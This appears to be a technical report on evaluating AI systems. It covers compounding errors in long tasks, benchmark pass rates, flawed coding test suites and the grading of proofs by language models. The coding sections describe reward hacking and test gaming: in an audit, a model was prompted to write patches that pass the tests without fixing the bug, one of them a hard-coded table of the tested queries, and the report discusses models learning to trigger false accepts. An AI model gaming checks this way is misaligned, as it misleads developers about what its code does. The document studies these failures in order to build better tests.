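In METR's data, repeated runs agree far more often than they would by chance. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, Zhao could reject both a constant and a declining average failure rate, under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. The result for a later release depends on how METR obtained the human times. It might mean that failure becomes more likely as work goes on, or only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao thinks settling this would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

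### Errors that make later steps harder

Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers in the conversation record with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers rose. With an error-free record, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did not explain their lower accuracy when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect does not occur in all language models.

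In software, an earlier error also stays in the code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of three to five related bugs from 54 Python projects. Averaged over seven models and three set-ups, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from code with correct fixes for all earlier bugs, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous repairs.

The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs and 75.9% of third bugs when it started from correct code. When it built on its own work, its success fell from 62.5% on the first bug to 40.5% on the second and 28.2% on the third. In one chain, the correct repair changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. For a later bug, the agent edited the right file correctly, but a test failed because of the three missing changes.

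The results for whole chains look quite different. The chains contain 3.04 bugs on average, so if agents fixed each bug independently with probability p, they would complete p^3.04 of the chains.

| Starting point for each repair | Bugs fixed | Whole chains, predicted | Whole chains, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 58.9% | 20% | 20.0% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 36.5% | 5% | 17.0% |

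Agents that inherited their own work fixed far fewer bugs but completed almost as many chains, because most of the additional failures were in chains that had already failed. Khanal and colleagues describe this persistence, and because of it the strict pass rate is still more than three times the prediction. The small drop from 20% to 17% probably includes repairs that passed their own tests but left a problem for the next repair.

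The exact match in the first row may partly result from how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs from correct starting points. That rule removes many chains with several failures, which hides some of the clustering.

### Recovery

An agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed much more often than pⁿ predicts. If it errs on 1% of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors before they matter, only 0.2% of steps end in a lasting error. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to about 346.

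Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise tries again up to R times. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that an accepted step is wrong. The chance of getting all N steps right is then at least:

[(1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α)]ᴺ

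The first factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes the check, and the second is the chance that the accepted attempt is correct. Both assume that all earlier steps were correct, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, the agent may try each step up to 12 times, and at most 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. The agent then completes the task correctly more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted steps were wrong, the formula could guarantee a success rate of no more than 37%, however many retries were allowed.

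Agents also have to act on the evidence they find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. Because the sample includes only failed runs, the study can't show how often agents recover and succeed.

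### Working through the legal benchmark's scores

Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. If errors on those criteria were independent, the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, would complete 0.963⁶⁰ of the tasks, or about 10%, but it completed 27.1%. The other seven models for which Vals AI listed both rates side by side in November 2026 also did better than independence would predict. The last column shows how many independent criteria per task would produce the observed result.

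| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Predicted for 60 criteria | Equivalent number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% | 35 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% | 37 |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | 9% | 35 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% | 35 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 6% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 6% | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 4% | 33 |
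| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% | 33 |

All eight models perform as if each task had 30 to 37 independent criteria. An obvious explanation is that failures cluster, since a memo that overlooks one legal issue fails several criteria at once.

But rubrics of different lengths would produce the same excess without clustering. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60. A model that met each criterion with probability 0.963 would complete 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, about 25% overall. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also produce an excess. A model that met 99% of the criteria on half the tasks and 93.6% on the other half would complete about 28%.

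There may even be no excess to explain. The average of 60 criteria comes from the public set, but Vals AI tests models on 120 held-out tasks and doesn't say how many criteria each has. If the held-out tasks averaged about 35 criteria, independence would fit the results well. Deciding between these explanations would require the number of criteria and the verdicts for each task.

Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max but completed more tasks, perhaps because its failures were concentrated in fewer documents. However, the difference in completed tasks is only four or five out of 120, which could be chance.

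A few bad criteria can also distort the strict rate. Before this version of the test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. If the held-out set had about 7,200 criteria, those 17 would have lowered the criterion pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but they could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

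The formula also figured in a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers.

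With 60 criteria, raising p, the chance of meeting each one, from 80% to 90% moves the strict pass rate from almost zero to 0.2%. Raising p from 95% to 99% moves it from 5% to 55%. Someone who sees only the strict rate might conclude that the model learned nothing for a long time and then learned the task all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, larger models seemed to gain the ability abruptly. When the researchers instead counted the character changes needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums, got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two measures,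 exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in neighbouring characters aren't independent, but treating them as independent still reproduced the shape of the curves.

Later work found jumps that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two sets of exam questions. Scores began to rise once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. The same turning point appeared in a continuous measure, the probability the models assigned to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in continuous measures such as word length and vocabulary, though these describe a model's text rather than its success at a task. A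 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a binary measure but gradually under a finer one. A user who needs correct sums does see a sudden improvement when the strict pass rate jumps, because nearly correct sums were no use to them. But the jump doesn't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model, or that the developer could not have predicted the improvement.

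### Which rates to report together

A benchmark should publish the strict pass rate, the criterion pass rate and the number of criteria in each task. Readers can then calculate the predicted strict pass rate for each task and see whether failures cluster. While the strict pass rate is near zero, the criterion pass rate is a better measure of progress.

Evaluations of work done in stages should report both how often each stage succeeds from a correct starting point and how often the whole task succeeds without interruption. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Milestone, a software benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone separately, but the best score was 38% when they worked through the milestones on a continuously changing code base. A developer needs both results, because the separate scores greatly overstate how well the agent performs on a long project,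 and the continuous score doesn't show whether to improve the individual repairs or the way the agent builds on them.

Evaluators should run each task several times and report both the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeed every time. Two models can both average 50% when one passes the same half of the tasks in every run and the other passes every task half the time. The first is useful to someone who can tell which half a new task belongs to, but every answer from the second needs a reliable check.

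## Grading code with test suites

Programs are usually graded with a test suite. A correct program must behave properly on every input it might receive, and there are usually too many to try them all. Passing every test therefore shows only that the program is right on a sample of those inputs.

The missing rule in the leap-year program affects one year in 400. If the tester had picked ten years at random, the chance of missing the fault would have been (399/400)¹⁰, or about 98%. The tester would have needed to check about 1,200 random years to have a 95% chance of catching it. A tester who knows the rule can catch the fault by testing only the year 2000.

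Programmers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage is a warning, since a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. But full coverage doesn't prove a program correct. The years 1900, 1996 and 2023 together run every branch of the leap-year program, and it passes all three tests even though it is missing a line it needs.

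A suite can also fail a correct program by testing for something the instructions don't require. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid coding task as one where all solutions that satisfy the instructions pass and all others fail. Many of the tasks that developers use to test and train AI models don't meet that standard.

### Two early metrics

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and reported two figures for each model. The test case average is the share of tests a program passes, averaged over problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The best model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, had a test case average of 10.15% and a strict accuracy of 1.12%.

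The average fraction of tests passed can mislead, since a program that prints "NO" for every input can pass half the tests of a yes-or-no problem without solving any of it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, dropped the average and reported only strict accuracy on APPS. The fraction of tests passed is still used in training as the pass-rate reward.

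Strict accuracy is only as reliable as the tests, and some APPS problems had just two. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 GPT-Neo programs that passed on such problems and found that 8 were wrong. They put the false accept rate below 1% because they divided those 8 by the 886 problems the model had not actually solved. Someone who wants to use a passing program needs to know what share of passing programs are wrong, which here was 8 out of 12. When a model can solve very few problems, even a suite that rejects 99% of wrong programs may pass more wrong programs than right ones.

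### How SWE-bench grades a repair

*SWE-bench* (2023) replaced short exercises with 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue (a user's report of a fault or missing feature) with the change a programmer made to resolve it. The AI agent gets the issue and the old code, and writes a patch (a set of edits). It never sees the tests, most of which the programmer added or edited along with the fix. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the problems.

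OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the programmer's fix, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as resolving the task only if it passes every test in both groups.

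Suppose a task has 3 fail-to-pass tests and 197 pass-to-pass tests. An empty patch passes 98.5% of them, so the share of tests passed would be almost meaningless. But if a patch must pass every test to get credit, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all score zero, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes.

Before adding a task, builders of coding-task collections usually check only that the programmer's fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) that this check shows a pass is possible, but not that the tests accept every correct fix or reject every incorrect one.

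### Tests that reject correct programs

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm their own fix and had no reason to allow for others. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to show type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the programmer created but the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the issue describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all three.

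Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. OpenAI had already screened the benchmark in 2024, discarding any task in which one of three reviewers saw a serious problem.

Hard tasks are more likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is too high for the benchmark as a whole. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of these patches may be wrong, because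 looser tests also pass incorrect patches. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither language model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

Tests that check unstated requirements can also favor models that have memorized details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

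Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a test for something the instructions didn't state. The team kept most of these and usually added a short statement of the missing requirement. To check a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from it, and the program had to pass the hidden tests.

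Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%. The difference is two tasks, so a couple of bad tests could change which model leads.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how easily a wrong patch can pass. The first version, from June 2026, reported that 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accept a wrong solution. Later papers often cite this finding, but Rajan lowered the main estimate in November.

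The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and asked for patches that pass without solving the problem. The model succeeded on 14 tasks, or 28.6%. For the revision, Rajan compared each passing patch with the correct fix by reading the edits and running both on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the correct fix, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, where a wrong patch passed. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a wrong patch passed on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks.

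| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the correct fix | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch can differ from the original fix and still be valid. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, and the sample comes from only two projects. But some of the passing patches are plainly wrong, including one that applied its settings only to the exact file names in the test.

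Models that are trying to solve a task pass with a wrong patch less often. Rajan used a language model to review 873 passing attempts from the training data of an open coding agent, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the figure was 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 26.1%, among the distinct passing patches that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote for SWE-Gym, a training collection. They counted damage to existing behaviour, whereas Rajan considered only differences on cases that the task describes. Their model was also much weaker than the top models on DeepSWE.

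The repair of SWE-Bench Pro did little about weak tests. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests but strengthened the tests of only one. Rajan later attacked 100 tasks from the repaired set with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of them. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries by a general rule but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

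False accepts and false rejects can cancel out in a benchmark score. *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 stored programs after correcting its benchmark's tests and descriptions. The grade changed for 170 programs (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate moved by only 0.2 percentage points. In training, each grade affects what the model learns from that program, so wrong grades still matter when they cancel out in the total.

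### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

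Not all of the rejected patches were wrong. Some failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, and those are false accepts. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current agents.

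### Training on a weak suite

A weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error doesn't average out as a random grading mistake might. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this harms a model, using tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

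Zhang trained two copies of the same model on the same 250 exercises with identical settings, rewarding one for passing all the original tests and the other for passing all the extra tests. Training used GRPO with groups of eight programs for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated it with five random seeds. Both copies then attempted 292 new exercises, which Zhang always graded with extra tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang used the same procedure on two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang had preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the method and the threshold for success before seeing the data.

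In the main model family, the copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other copy, but scored 0.20 points lower on the new exercises (90% confidence interval, 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points. The extra training reward therefore came from easier grading, not greater ability.

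The weak suite had still rewarded a lot of bad code. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found real bugs in 47.6% of them. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input that the exercise didn't allow. The share with real bugs was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for the Llama model, though Zhang checked the Llama programs least thoroughly. The overall share was 68.8% under the first set of classification rules and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests, so a developer shouldn't assume that the stronger suite is right whenever two suites disagree.

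Zhang attributes the small effect to training mostly selecting mistakes the models already made. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so training does not favor the wrong one over the right one. The danger comes from groups where every passing program is wrong, because all the positive reinforcement then goes to faulty code. These made up about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

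The experiment can't rule out harm in larger models, longer tasks or longer training. Zhang ran the other two model families for 800 steps and again saw no growth in false accepts, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four points. Five seeds are too few to reliably detect a loss of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Training improved the main model's scores on new exercises by only about two points, so a loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled most of the benefit.

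A more capable model might also learn to exploit the tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of grading error matters more than its frequency. If a model can learn to trigger a false accept, its real performance can stall or collapse, even when the error is rare at first.

The SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that false rejects can do more damage than false accepts. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software repairs and tested it on two benchmarks. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised the model's benchmark scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests to catch false accepts made no detectable difference, but these tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false accepts. The study used one model, three seeds and 80 training steps.

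Tests still need to be checked even if tasks that the model never solves are discarded. Among the tasks that the model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, but such tasks produce almost no training signal. Faulty tests do harm in tasks that the model sometimes solves. For example, one issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the text, but the test required the exact original sentence. All eight programs in one group added a warning, and only the two that reproduced the sentence earned a reward.

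### Auditing a suite before training

Zhang also describes a cheap way to find weak tests before training begins. Combined with the lessons of the other audits, it gives the following procedure:

1. Sample 16 programs per task from the untrained model.
2. Run every program on the current suite and on a stronger one. The task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the current suite that fail the stronger one. If 12 programs pass the current suite and 3 of those fail the stronger one, the leakiness is 0.25.
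3. Read the programs on which the suites disagree, and correct the stronger suite where it is at fault.
4. Rank the tasks by how many wrong programs they would reward, and repair the worst first.
5. Run each new test on a correct solution, which must pass, and on the wrong program it targets, which must fail.
6. Repeat the audit on programs that the model writes during training.

In the main experiment, leakiness before training predicted fairly well where later false accepts would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false accepts.

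The fifth step is necessary when a language model writes the new tests. Rajan found that 61.9% of such tests failed on the correct fix. In one run, a model judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The sixth step catches tasks where the first sample was too small. If only four programs pass the current suite and all four pass the stronger one, the true leakiness could be as high as 60%. Programs from the training runs exposed 74 leaky tasks that Zhang's first audit had missed.

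If no program passes the current suite, leakiness is undefined, and the tests may be rejecting correct work. The developer can then ask an engineer who hasn't seen the reference solution to write a program from the instructions alone. If that program is correct but fails the suite, the instructions or the tests need fixing.

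## Grading written and formal proofs

A proof has to hold in every case it covers, so its grader must follow the whole argument, whereas a test suite checks a program on only a sample of inputs. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, which software can't run directly. A person or a language model has to read these proofs and decide how to treat gaps that the author could probably have filled. Graders don't have to make that decision for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, because software checks every step.

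### What counts as a correct proof

The simplest grade for a written proof is "correct" or "incorrect", which suits a reader who wants to rely on the theorem. But almost every written proof skips something, so graders still need a rule for which omissions to accept.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, wrote such a rule for 13 judges, all of them former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available at an olympiad. The instructions gave examples on both sides of the line:

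| Tolerable | Disqualifying |
|---|---|
| A small calculation error that is easy to fix | Calling a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious |
| A missed special case that is easy to settle | Leaving out long algebra, even if the proof outlines the method |
| A skipped step that follows with little work | Generalizing from a pattern without proving it |
| | Citing a theorem that does not exist or is hard to find online |

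The prompt instructed the models not to skip steps, so the judges had to assume that a model could not prove any step it called trivial.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. The true error rate may be higher, because two judges who overlook the same error also agree.

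*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a minor correction. Experts graded 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. They had to read each proof to the end, because the first mistake is often a harmless slip and the fatal error comes later. A grader who stopped at the first mistake could reject a sound proof over a slip in notation, or classify a broken proof as repairable.

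### Marking schemes for the 0 to 7 scale

Olympiads give each proof 0 to 7 points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes four natural bands on this scale: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a fully correct one. Each problem has a marking scheme that lists checkpoints that earn points, items that earn nothing, and deductions.

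One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that is not a real number. The scheme has four checkpoints:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
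- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

Quoting theorems or working through particular examples earns no points. A proof loses one point for a minor gap. It can score at most 5 if its last step is flawed, and at most 3 if it stops after the second step. Points from the checkpoints are added together, while the caps act as a mild veto by limiting the total.

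The main idea must also be worth at least 4 of the 7 points, so routine work can't earn a high score. If several deductions apply, the grader takes only the largest. If there are several ways to prove the theorem, the grader scores the answer against each one separately and keeps the highest total, so a student can't combine points from the beginnings of two unfinished proofs.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote these schemes from the official solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be good. The most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma (an intermediate result) without proving it. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution too closely. For one olympiad problem, the human scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the student proved, but the generated scheme gave them for the steps of the official proof. A student who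 proved a weaker bound by another method could therefore earn points only under the human scheme.

### One flawed proof graded both ways

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n, and a model gives this answer:

> n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. The product is therefore divisible by 6. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, n⁵ − n equals 0, 30, 240, 1,020 and 3,120. These are all divisible by 5, so n⁵ − n is always divisible by 5. Since 5 and 6 have no common factor, n⁵ − n is divisible by 30.

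The theorem is true, but five examples don't prove a claim about every whole number. A marking scheme might give 1 point for the factoring, 1 for divisibility by 6, 4 for divisibility by 5 and 1 for combining the two, with nothing for checking particular values. The proof would earn 3 points out of 7 and a verdict of "incorrect".

The proof is missing only one sentence. The remainder of n⁵ − n after division by 5 depends only on the remainder of n, and the numbers from 1 to 5 cover all five possible remainders. A generous judge might therefore treat the omission as a skipped step that follows with little work. The instructions of Dekoninck and colleagues suggest not excusing it, because the proof generalizes from a pattern and doesn't show that its author knew why five cases were enough.

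| Version of the proof | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence about remainders | Correct | 7 |
| With that sentence, but with 4⁵ − 4 miscalculated as 1,010 | Correct | 6 |
| Without that sentence | Incorrect | 3 |
| Only the factoring | Incorrect | 1 |

The points show a teacher or developer how much of the proof the author completed, but neither grade shows that the third version is one sentence away from full marks.

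Grading with points can also help to choose the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had the model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts scored all 464 on the 0 to 7 scale. Picking the best proof for each problem would have averaged 4.62 points. When o3 could only grade proofs as "correct" or "incorrect", the proofs it picked averaged 2.48. ProofGrader, which takes the median of five o3 grades on the same 0 to 7 scale, picked proofs averaging 4.14.

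This comparison favours the finer scale in two ways. ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and Ma and colleagues found that o3 chose much worse proofs when it used the same scale without them. They also measured success in average points, but raising the chosen proof's score from 2 to 4 does little for someone who needs a valid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues counted how often the chosen proof was correct, using o4-mini both to write and to select the proofs. On 60 problems, selection by a 0–7 score and selection by a simple verdict both stopped improving after about five attempts. Methods that compared the proofs in pairs did about 10 percentage points better than either. The finer scale therefore seems to help most when a marking scheme defines what its points mean.

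### Where language-model graders fail

ProofGrader came out of a larger test in which six language models graded 435 proofs of 145 olympiad and undergraduate competition problems. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, o3 graded weak proofs, those that experts had scored 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 points too high. One proof relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers it has to cover. With the solution and scheme, o3 identified this error and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Of the 20 proofs whose two grades differed most, 80% were polished in style but contained a fundamental error.

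The marking scheme improved o3's grading more than the solution did. o3's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points with neither, 1.33 with the solution alone, 1.07 with the scheme alone and 0.96 with both. These figures may overstate o3's accuracy, because the experts used the same schemes and could also consult an AI-written assessment of each proof. When Ma and colleagues generated new schemes with the same model and prompt, the average difference rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points.

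ProofGrader scored about 11% of the proofs more than a point too high and about 12% more than a point too low. Scores were too high when a proof had the structure expected under the scheme but a false central claim, and ProofGrader often treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. Scores were too low when a model abandoned a bad start and then gave a complete, valid proof, because ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned part.

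It also penalized some flaws twice. The divisibility proof loses the 4 points for one checkpoint because the argument about 5 is missing. A grader that then deducts 2 more for a "major gap" reduces the score from 3 to 1, although the proof has only one fault. The rule that only the largest deduction applies doesn't prevent this, because the first loss is a missed checkpoint, not a deduction.

Grades for geometry proofs were especially unstable. These proofs are often long chains of steps in which similar triangles give ratios, and the ratios show that three lines meet at a point. If one step is missing, the grader may overlook the gap and give too high a grade, or it may treat everything after the gap as unproven and give too low a grade. ProofGrader discounted most of a sound argument because of a single mislabelled point.

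Models also differ in how strictly they grade. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics. Three models graded one another's solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2026, and people then reviewed every grade. The table shows the resulting scores as percentages of full marks.

| Grader | Solutions by GPT-5.4 | Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 |
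|---|---|---|---|
| People, after review | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Three models combined | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |

Gemini scored its own solutions 11 points too high and Claude's 19 points too high, so general leniency explains more of its error than a preference for its own work. GPT-5.4's grades were almost exactly right. The reviewers started from the automated grades, which may make the agreement between their grades and the automated ones look better than it is.

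#### Planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025, so that they could control the mistakes rather than rely on those that models happened to make. They chose a target grade at random and inserted errors that should lower the score to that grade. The resulting 48 solutions contained 71 planted errors, though a few solutions had none. The most common errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18), followed by conceptual errors, calculation slips and incomplete explanations.

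Two people graded every solution. Ospanov and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. The two graders' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

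None of the 20 models matched this when each graded in the ordinary way. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, scoring 0.69 with a reference solution, a marking scheme and the average of 16 readings. Without the solution and scheme, GPT-5 mini did best, with 0.53. Even with the scheme, GPT-4o gave 3 points too many on average, and its error was close to that of a grader who always awards full marks.

Some models graded worse when they were given the marking scheme and reference solution. The kappa for Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models tended to award most of the points on every line of the scheme. The test design probably makes this worse, because a correct solution with a few planted errors still matches the reference almost line by line, so a grader that looks for familiar phrases will find nearly all of them.

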